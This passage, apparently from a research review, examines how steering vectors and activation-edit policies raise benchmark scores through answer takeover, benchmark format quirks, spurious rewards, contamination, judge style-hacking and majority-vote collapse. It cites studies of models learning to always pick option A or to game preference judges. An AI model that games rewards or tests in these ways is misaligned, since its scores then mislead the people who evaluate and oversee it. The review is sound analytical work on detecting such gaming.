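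Later work questioned how to interpret these scores. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that choosing probes by selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, which may not be the ones that best reveal what a model has learned.

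Control tasks can also be applied to methods that change activations rather than read them. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted them to compare such methods. For an intervention policy, an experimenter could assign a random answer to each training question and reward the policy whenever the base model gives that answer. If the policy scored nearly as well as it did on the real answers, it would have enough capacity to memorise the benchmark. A low score would not rule out takeover, because a policy that had learned to play tic-tac-toe could dictate good moves and still fail to memorise random ones.

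### Edits that make an untrained network solve a task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to takeover through activation edits. It studies a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The method uses an alignment map, a trained, reversible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the variable's coordinates from one activation to the other, converts the result back and lets the network finish. The network passes the test if its output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

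One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's variable records which of the two names appears again. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps by gradient descent through frozen language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible, nonlinear map, the edited models passed 100% of the tests even when the language models were untrained and had random weights.

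An untrained network cannot solve the task, so the map must have learned to solve it and to write the answer into the activations. This clearly meets the test for takeover. The network still contributed, because its activations preserved which words were in the sentence and its remaining layers turned the edited activation into a name.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions. One generalises the forcing condition by requiring every layer to have, for each possible output, an activation that produces it. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it already solves the task. The untrained models violate the last assumption, so the experiments went beyond the cases the theorem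 covers. But the theorem does not guarantee that training can find the map or that the map will work on new inputs.

In the experiments, the trained maps worked on new sentences with names from training, but accuracy was low when training and test sentences had no names in common. Someone training a policy on open-ended questions could therefore detect this kind of takeover with test questions whose answers never occurred in training. The check is weaker when the possible answers are few and fixed, such as the digits 1 to 9 or the letters A to D, because the policy practises writing all of them during training.

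Restricting the maps to linear functions also helped. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy broadly followed how well the model itself performed the task. Sometimes the maps did better than the model, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps can partly learn the task.

These maps were trained with the correct output for every example and with gradients through the network that indicated how to produce it. An intervention policy that learns only from a final score would have to find the same edits by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows that activation edits can carry out a takeover, but gives little indication of how often reinforcement learning would find one.

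### Has an intervention policy taken over?

There appears to be no documented case of takeover by an intervention policy trained with reinforcement learning. The Steerer is the best candidate, but the evidence is inconclusive. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always secures at least a draw, so a policy that knew the right moves and could force them would never lose. With the Steerer, the language model drew only 19.2% of its games against a perfect opponent. Either the Steerer had not learned the right moves, or its 20 features were too weak to impose them. It could still have taken over in one position, where it pushed the model strongly towards "seven". Replaying its edits on a prompt without a board would help settle this, but no such test appears to have been published.

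Other systems offer even less evidence that a policy produces the answer in the base model's place. A constant vector, such as the one that makes "To" the likely first token, cannot encode a different answer for each problem. The drone policy that could edit the whole activation was free to override the base model, but few of its drones arrived safely. In the team of language models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the planner ended up doing most of the reasoning, but it was itself a language model that could solve the problems.

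Takeover is therefore most plausible when the edits can be large and the task, such as a simple game, has answers that a small network can learn and express in a few tokens.

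## Exploiting the format and answer patterns of a benchmark

A policy can score well without knowing the answers, which a policy that takes over has to know, if it exploits a benchmark quirk. A benchmark quirk is a pattern in the questions or scoring that earns points without the skill under test. For example, if the correct option on a test is usually the longest one, a system that always picks the longest option will do well even in subjects it knows nothing about.

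### Quirks and hidden skills

Multiple-choice tests have many quirks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
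| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |

Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. Training on correct answers therefore taught it to use cues it had made little use of before, and an intervention policy rewarded for correct letters gets a similar training signal. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that also sees the question need not rely on these cues. Their figures measure the accuracy a model could reach by using the shortcut, not how often models use it.

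A policy can also raise a score through elicitation, by getting the base model to use a skill it already has. In principle, an experimenter can distinguish this from exploiting a quirk of the benchmark by removing the quirk while still testing the same skill, for example by shuffling the options or asking for the answer in another form. The gain should survive this change only if it came from elicitation.

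In practice, it is hard to tell elicitation from exploiting the format, because a model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. In their first study of steering vectors, Sinii and colleagues gave a reward only if a correct answer appeared inside a LaTeX box, a command that draws a frame around the result. The vectors raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.63% to 73.84%. One fixed vector per layer can't teach a model arithmetic, so most of the skill must have been there already. The model may have scored 0.63% because it failed to reason step by step, or because it didn't put its answers in a box. Fixing either problem raises the score, but fixing the first is elicitation, while fixing the second is closer to exploiting the format.

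Vectors trained on GSM8K also raised the same model's accuracy on MATH, a harder set, from 1.51% to 48.69%. But MATH answers had to be in a box too, so the vectors may have improved the model's formatting rather than its reasoning.

### Valid letters on MMLU

One experiment with an intervention policy does measure how much of a gain comes from format. It is part of Cho and colleagues' work on Control Reinforcement Learning. Apart from two refusal benchmarks, their policies had these results:

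| Task | Gemma 2 2B, unedited | With policy | Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.06% | 55.37% | 61.41% | 62.33% |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.30% | 30.49% | 32.13% | 33.16% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 60.17% | 65.86% | 83.97% | 85.04% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 84.38% | 84.85% | 90.07% | 90.16% |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.78% | 4.00% | 0.43% | 0.96% |
| GSM8K | 54.62% | 55.65% | – | – |

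The Gemma figures are averages over three runs. Most gains are around one point or less. The two large gains, on MMLU and ambiguous BBQ items, are on tests where a simple change in the model's answer pattern could raise the score.

On MMLU, the model writes a single token and scores a point if that token is the correct letter. Without edits, Gemma often wrote an asterisk or a blank instead, which counted as a wrong answer. The asterisk may have been the start of a bolded letter, cut off by the one-token limit. Cho and colleagues call removing these outputs "hallucination mitigation", although an asterisk is not a false statement.

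A later test restricted the unedited model's output to the letters A to D. This requires no training, because the program picks the letter with the highest logit among the four.

| Condition on MMLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.5% |
| Unedited, valid letters only | 55.19% |
| Learned policy, one run | 55.55% |
| Learned policy, average of three runs | 55.37% |

The restriction alone gained 3.69 points, about 91% of the 4.05 points that the policy gained over the unedited model in a single run. Cho and colleagues take the remaining 0.36 points as confirmation that the policy does more than correct the format. With the policy's three-run average, however, the remainder is 0.18 points, about as large as the standard deviation between runs (0.16).

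A constant edit could achieve the same gain as the restriction. Suppose the asterisk has a logit of 3, B has 2.5 and the other letters have 1 or less, so the model writes an asterisk. An edit that adds 1 to the logits of all four letters keeps them in the same order but raises B to 3.5, so the model writes B. The policy would earn the reward for B without any information about the question.

Cho and colleagues also tried five fixed strengths for the edits, and the best accuracy was 55.4%, again close to what the restriction achieves. But adding the policy to a fine-tuned version of the model raised accuracy from 55.7% to 56.1%. A model fine-tuned on the task presumably already answers with valid letters, so this is weak evidence that the policy slightly improves the answers themselves. Cho and colleagues report no spread between runs for this result.

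Whether the format repair is a hack depends on how people use the score. The repair helps a program that needs the model to answer with a letter. But it is a mistake to interpret the three-point gain as better knowledge of law or biology, and changing a setting would have produced nearly the same gain.

It is hard to tell what a policy has learned from the labels of the features it chooses. On GSM8K, one of the features that most often corrected wrong answers was labelled as instances of the word "vice". It made 11 corrections and caused 4 new errors, while a feature labelled "mathematical expressions or equations" made 1 correction and caused 10 errors. Some such mismatches will occur by chance when a policy can choose among 16,000 features, but Cho and colleagues also conclude that labels have limited predictive value.

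### "Unknown" as a universal answer

BBQ questions are about people from different social groups. An item might mention an old and a young job applicant and ask which one struggled with the computer. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so the correct option is always the one that means "unknown". The disambiguated version adds the missing fact, which makes one of the two people the correct option.

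A policy that always makes the base model answer "unknown" would therefore score perfectly on the ambiguous items and get every disambiguated item wrong:

| Policy | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 60.17% | 84.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B, learned policy | 65.86% | 84.85% |

The learned policy did not go that far. It could still have made "unknown" somewhat more likely everywhere, which would change the answer only where the model was nearly undecided. The gain of 5.69 points on ambiguous items, against 0.47 on disambiguated ones, fits this explanation. The ambiguous items also had more room for improvement, but that explains only part of the difference, because the net gain equaled 14% of the errors on ambiguous items and 3% of the errors on disambiguated ones.

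Cho and colleagues do not say whether they trained one policy for both ambiguous and disambiguated items or a separate policy for each. If one policy produced both results, they are good evidence against a simple preference for "unknown", since such a preference should have lowered the score on disambiguated items. If the policies were separate, the policy for ambiguous items never lost reward for answering "unknown", and the result on disambiguated items is no evidence about whether it had that preference. Both Gemma results come from edits at layer 5, so a single policy is possible. In Llama, the edits were at layer 7 for ambiguous items and layer 30 for disambiguated ones, so the policies must have been different. The paper also treats the two types as separate tasks with different best layers, which makes separate policies more likely for Gemma too.

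Running the ambiguous-item policy on disambiguated items would answer the question. Repeating the valid-letters test on BBQ would also help, since the model answers with a single token there too and some of the gain may come from format.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The standard deviation between runs was 3.03 points, and in a single run without an example question in the prompt, the policy gained only 2.78 points on ambiguous items and 1.31 on disambiguated ones.

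### Truthful answers with no content

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has a similar loophole. It contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so "I have no comment" passes. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions and humans on 94%, but a policy that made the base model decline every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether answers were informative. A policy rewarded only for truthfulness could still exploit the loophole.

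The multiple-choice form of the test had a different weakness, which its creators describe in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). The original method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each answer, but other researchers later began to show models all the options together. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another. Suppose the question is whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the options are "Yes, with the naked eye", "Yes, without a telescope" and "No". The first two mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so the answer must be "No". Choosing the odd one out gives high accuracy even without the question.

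The creators replaced this form with one that has a single wrong option per question, which removes the paraphrases. Chandak and colleagues' classifier nevertheless scored 83% on the new version. One of the remaining cues may be very simple. According to *Judging by the Cover*, an analysis of surface features in TruthfulQA, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Consider a rule that picks the answer with a negation if exactly one of the two has it, and otherwise guesses. If the openings of the two answers were independent, the rule would be right

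0.25 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.72 ≈ 0.60

of the time. The first term covers pairs where only the true answer opens with a negation (another 4.5% of pairs mislead the rule), and the second covers the 72% where it has to guess. In free-form answers, a steering vector that promotes "No" as the first word might pick up some of the same advantage, because so many of the questions invite a "yes" to a popular myth.

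### When the correct answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested whether a policy learns to exploit such quirks during reinforcement learning by building an extreme one into the training data. They turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions and always made A the correct option. A model earned reward for the correct letter and for following the required format. Choosing A without reading the problem earned the same reward as solving it, so the training score could not distinguish between the two.

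The test questions had the correct answer in random positions. Training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised its share of A answers from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up answering A 99% of the time. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

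After training, some models still reasoned correctly but no longer used that reasoning to choose their answer, and picked A instead. A language model acting as judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong letter in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct result, found it in 19%. These two figures are far apart, but both measures were low (0% and 6%) in models trained on shuffled options.

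The preference for answer A also carried over to other subjects. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of A answers rose from 27% to 77%. On one prompt that offered a harmful and an honest option, the same model chose the harmful one in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. After 200 further training steps on shuffled maths questions, some models still favoured A on MMLU.

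Mishra and colleagues trained low-rank adapters that change the weights, so their result is evidence about reinforcement learning in general. An activation edit could learn the same habit even more easily, since adding a constant vector at the last layer is enough to raise the logit of A. Mishra and colleagues classify the failure as goal misgeneralisation, because every rewarded answer in training was correct. The score becomes misleading only if the benchmark shares the pattern, as it would if its questions came from the same unshuffled set.

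### What the word "To" accounts for

The last-layer vector that promotes "To" in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best-understood trained edit, since adding the word to the prompt recovers about 75% of the vector's gain. Sinii and colleagues found the word by multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix, where "To" was the best match. They then measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 1,000 prompts and found the largest increases for "To" at the start of the answer.

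The vector is the same at every token, but it mostly affects the first one, because "To" is already a plausible first word for a solution and is hardly ever a plausible next word in the middle of an equation. Raising a logit by 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 20% to 65% but a probability of 0.01% only to 0.07%.

Sinii and colleagues also tested vectors at other layers, and did so in two ways. They either sampled each token at random according to its probability, as in training, or always took the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. The figures are average accuracies over six maths benchmarks:

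| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled | Greedy | Llama 3.1 8B, sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 24.8% | 11.7% | 21.5% |
| Vector at last layer | 29.4% | 38.7% | 14.7% | 21.6% |
| Vector at second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 39.6% | 20.1% | 23.1% |
| Vector at layer 14 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 46.0% | 26.4% | 28.4% |

In Llama, the last-layer vector did not closely match any single token, not even "Step". It gained only 3 points with sampling and almost nothing with greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also disturbs later tokens, where it is unhelpful.

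Switching from random sampling to greedy decoding raises the unedited models' scores by about 10 points. For Llama, this is two thirds of the gap between the unedited model and full fine-tuning when both are sampled. A policy that trains with random sampling can therefore earn reward by making the output less random. An operator could get much of that benefit by changing the decoding setting, as with the valid letters on MMLU.

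The decoding method also partly explains why vectors at layers before the last do better. In Qwen, the second-to-last layer beats the last layer by 7.5 points with sampling but only 0.9 with greedy decoding. The vector at layer 14 still leads by 4.6 points with greedy decoding, so it is a better example of an edit that does more than choose an opening word.

Sinii and colleagues found direct evidence that these vectors work differently. When they added the second-to-last vector after the final layer, so that no layer processed it, it had a similar effect to the last-layer vector. The rest of its gain therefore depends on the final layer, mostly on the MLP. Besides "To", the second-to-last vector promotes words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and tokens that start a new line or a comment in Python code. Vectors at earlier layers also change the final activation in a direction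 quite unlike the last-layer vector, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21. It is still unknown what the middle-layer vectors do in detail.

The opening word accounts for most of one vector's gain in one model, but nobody yet knows whether the gains from the best-performing vectors come from a simple habit or from better reasoning.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly brings out habits the model already has, accurate rewards may not matter much. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The gains on MATH-500 were:

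| Reward given for | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The required format only | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues found that such rewards often failed to help other model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

A gain from random rewards is surprising because such rewards should cancel out. If R does not depend on the answer, then the average policy-gradient update is

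average of (R − b) ∇ log π = (average of R − b) × (average of ∇ log π) = 0

since the average of ∇ log π under the policy's own samples is always zero. Individual runs can still drift by chance, but not in any preferred direction.

Shao and colleagues suspect that a safeguard in the training algorithm, GRPO, makes common behaviours more common. GRPO ignores further updates to a token once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. GRPO therefore cuts off some downward updates to this token but no upward ones. One common behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing Python code without running it. The second-to-last vector favours Python comments, which suggests the same habit.

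*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this safeguard explains the gains. It argues that an accurate model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce a mistake.

Other critics doubt the gains themselves. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reports of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured the untrained model under poor conditions, and that training should at least beat a good prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that a "spurious prompt" alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did.

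### The dispute over contamination

Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, neither model reproduced any problems.

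Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made it worse. They conclude that spurious rewards help Qwen recall memorised answers. They also found that the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, substantially lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain came from training largely restoring the accuracy the model had without the template.

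*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorisation in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo 2. On LiveMathBench, spurious rewards produced only a marginal gain, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this gain to skills the model already had, such as laying out a solution in a standard way.

Contamination may also explain part of the "To" vector's gain, because MATH-500 is one of the six benchmarks in its average. Solutions that Qwen memorised may begin with "To". In one example from Wu and colleagues, Qwen completes a truncated problem and then begins its correct solution with "To determine". But memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the last-layer vector also raised sampled accuracy from 8.3% to 20.5% on Minerva, where Qwen could complete only 0.37% of the truncated problems.

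The most recent evidence weakens the case that contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated problems, using versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of training. In one experiment, they replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

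The model could not have learned to solve anything from nonsensical questions, so it must have become more likely to respond usefully to the instruction. But the instruction was to give both reasoning and a specific answer line, so the experiment does not distinguish better use of a skill from better formatting.

The best run also overstates the typical gain. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two saved versions of the model on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version started at 13.5% and reached as much as 80%, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. When the answers came from the later version itself, its average gain was 13.7 points. Choosing the best run requires knowing which answers are correct, which reintroduces some of the information that the random rewards left out.

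## Exploiting a judge's taste for style

Unlike the benchmarks discussed so far, many tasks have no answer key, either because they are open-ended or because nobody has collected the answers. Designers then take the reward from a judge, which can be a record of people's preferences, a model trained to predict them, or the base model's most frequent answer. A policy can earn a high reward from any of these judges through surface properties such as length, layout or consistency.

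### How a judge acquires a taste

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person or a language model preferred. A reward model is a network that learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for these choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the longer answer won 70% of the comparisons because longer answers tended to be more complete. A reward model whose scores depended only on which answer was longer could match that win rate by scoring the longer one ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses length to illustrate how a correlation in the comparisons becomes a target, so that a policy learns to write needlessly long answers. The policy may also produce kinds of answers that were rare in the comparisons, which forces the reward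 model to extrapolate.

A judge's consistent taste does more harm than random mistakes. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) calculated the training updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers to maths problems. They then estimated the cosine between each update and the update from correct labels in a large batch. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

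| Reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped by a rule based on length | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| A learned reward model | 0.98 |
| Length alone | −0.42 |

A judge's random errors push the model in different directions on different prompts and cancel out, but a preference for a certain length pushes it the same way on every prompt. Intervention policies are probably at least as sensitive to this preference, because a constant edit can capture only what many prompts have in common. The figures for the reward model's apparently small shortfall describe the update before any training, when the policy has not yet moved towards answers that the reward model misjudges.

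### Overoptimisation and what followed

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens as a policy trained against a proxy reward model moves further from its starting point. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained the proxy models on its choices. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined. Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

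Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified setting in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s:

gain in true quality ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. More data helps slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, though log M explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled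 answers, or reweighted those samples, so they did not test the law on a trained policy.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a policy's true performance depends on how accurately the proxy ranks the best answers, not on the proxy's average accuracy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a judge that reasons more is not necessarily harder to exploit.

### An adapter that learned formatting

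FSRL, the adapter that edits SAE features at one layer, is the clearest case of style exploitation by activation edits. Ferrao and colleagues trained it at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, using preference pairs from UltraFeedback. A penalty on the size of the edits kept them sparse. The 9B adapter changed an average of 58 of about 16,000 features per token.

The training objective was SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). For each pair of answers, the loss is

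log(1 + exp(γ − β(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)))

where ℓ₁ is the average log-probability per token that the edited model assigns to the preferred answer, ℓ₂ is the same for the rejected answer, β is 10 and γ is 5. Because this is an offline preference loss and not reinforcement learning on sampled outputs, the edited model generated no answers during training, and nothing penalised it for writing badly.

The loss depends only on the gap between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. When both are −1, the loss is 5.01. An edit that lowers them to −3 and −3.5 reduces the loss to 0.69, even though it makes the tokens of the preferred answer about seven times less likely. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to produce either answer.

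The last column of the table below gives length-corrected scores from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares a model's answers with reference answers.

| Model | Preference loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, unedited | 6.99 | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 8.48% |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | – |
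| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 0.98% |
| 2B, FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 42.34 | 60.13 | 1.97 | 2.93% |
| 9B, unedited | 6.09 | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 34.71% |
| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 58.24 | 59.4 | 77.78 | – |
| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 0.20% |
| 9B, FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 40.49 | 62.80 | 18.57 | 5.57% |

The 9B adapter reached a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning, but its accuracy on school maths fell from 75.73% to zero, and its win rate under a second judge fell from 34.71% to 0.20%.

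Printed samples, apparently from the 2B adapter, show the faults that the second judge penalized. The edited model left out spaces between words, scattered bold markers through the text and switched to other scripts. The five strongest edits were to the same features on three unrelated prompts, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music of the 1920s. The features' labels included legal terminology, the start of a document and mathematical notation. This is close to the predicted constant edit, although the adapter could still vary its weaker edits between prompts.

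To measure the role of style, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their text descriptions. "Style" covered punctuation, lists, headings and other formatting, and "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. In the 9B model, the adapter raised the style share of active features by 256%, from 11.7% to about 42%, and lowered the alignment share by 54%, from 19.2% to about 9%. A larger style share leaves less room for everything else, but that alone would have cut the alignment share by only about a third.

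They then switched off the trained adapter's edits to one category at a time and measured the preference loss again:

| Edits switched off | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off style edits hurt performance about 37 times as much per feature as switching off alignment edits in the 2B model, and about 5.5 times as much in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter used presentation as a stand-in for quality, which they call "style-hacking".

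The evidence for this is much stronger in the smaller model. In the 2B model, style features were active about four times as often as alignment features, and removing them raised the loss about 50 times as much. In the 9B model, style features were active nearly five times as often, but removing them raised the loss only 3.6 times as much, so the difference per feature may reflect how often the adapter used each category rather than how much each use contributed.

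### What caused the damage?

Training on preferences can ruin mathematical ability even without activation editing. Ferrao and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 2B model themselves with similar settings, and its GSM8K score fell from 53.45 to 4.40, further than it did with FSRL. The fully fine-tuned 9B model kept its maths skills, but it was a public checkpoint from SimPO's creators, so the 9B comparison can't separate the effect of activation editing from other differences in training.

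Two adapters can fit the same preference data almost equally well and do very different amounts of damage. An earlier version of the 2B adapter reached a loss of 2.60, close to the final version's 2.58, but still scored 44.05 on GSM8K. It used a different sparse autoencoder, edited more features per token (360 instead of 95), and could push feature activations below zero, which never happens in an unedited SAE. Because the versions differed in all three ways at once, it is unclear which difference protected the model's maths.

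Ferrao and colleagues suspect that SimPO's lack of a KL penalty allowed the adapter to push style features to extreme values. This is plausible, since lower learning rates did not make the text noticeably more coherent. But they did not train an adapter with a penalty, so the explanation remains untested.

They also suggest that the features are entangled, with those used for formatting also serving other purposes. On three benchmarks, features labelled as style accounted for 46–53% of feature activation in the unedited 2B model, compared with 16–21% in the 9B model. Features that account for half of a model's activation on maths problems probably do more than format text. Retraining the adapters without these features lowered the 2B adapter's GSM8K score from 7.05 to 1.97 but raised the 9B adapter's from 0.00 to 18.57. Ferrao and colleagues argue that the 2B adapter had lost its main means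 of control and turned to more disruptive edits, while the 9B adapter had lost a source of interference. Their explanation fits both results, but they seem to have developed it after seeing them.

Even in the 9B model, retraining without style features recovered only a quarter of the drop in GSM8K score and a sixth of the drop in win rate. The loss rose only to 2.62, still below that of full fine-tuning, so the adapter had learned other edits that lowered the loss almost as well and still caused most of the drop in both scores.

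Imperfect labels make it hard to say whether those other edits were also about style. When one of the authors checked a sample of 300 features from the 9B model by hand, the automatic labels had caught only 23 of the 67 style features. If the sample is representative, the retrained adapter could still use about two thirds of the style features, so the experiment may understate how much harm style edits caused. Only about half of the features labelled as alignment features were labelled correctly. Even if the mislabelled ones contributed nothing, which would narrow the gap between style and alignment features as much as possible, style features would still have had about 3 times the effect per feature in the 9B model and 22 times in the 2B model.

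The MMLU scores also need caution. The unedited models scored 30.11 and 33.86, where guessing gives 25. These scores are implausibly low for a model that solves three quarters of GSM8K, and Cho and colleagues measured 52% for an unedited Gemma 2 2B. The unedited models probably lost points because of how they formatted their answers, so the adapters' MMLU gains of about 10 to 12 points may come from fixing the format, as with the valid letters in that experiment. A GSM8K score of exactly zero may likewise mean that the scoring program could not find a readable answer, not that the model could no longer do arithmetic.

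With reinforcement learning, a judge would have scored the policy's own text and presumably marked down words without spaces. The policy might then have avoided this failure and found one that the judge could not detect. FSRL is therefore good evidence that edits to a frozen model can satisfy preference data largely through style, but weaker evidence about what a policy would learn from sampled rewards.

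### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting removes the outside judge. The model answers the same question several times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and each sample that matches the label earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that the majority answer is usually more accurate than a single sample. But the reward measures only agreement, so a model can also earn it by repeatedly giving the same wrong answer.

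Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the model answers 15 with probability 0.5, 12 with probability 0.4 and 9 with probability 0.1. Ten samples might contain five 15s, four 12s and one 9. With a reward of +1 for agreeing with the majority and −1 otherwise, the average reward is 0. If each answer has its own logit, the average REINFORCE update with a step size of 1 changes the logits like this:

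| Answer | Reward | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | +1 | +0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 12 (correct) | −1 | −0.4 | 40% | 23% |
| 9 (wrong) | −1 | −0.1 | 10% | 8% |

The next vote is even more likely to favour 15. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. When two answers start out close, chance also affects which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, simulated one such case, and the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time. They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions and continued some runs for 300 steps. Once an answer had reached a probability of 95%, no other answer overtook it in any of 1,792 cases.

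This effect is weaker in a real network because questions share parameters. In one training batch, Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 maths questions where the majority answer was wrong. The combined update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the errors on different questions mostly cancelled out. But the protection was incomplete. After 20 training steps, the model's majority answers on MATH-500 were correct 77.2% of the time when it was trained with voting and 84.5% when it was trained with true labels.

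### Steering without labels

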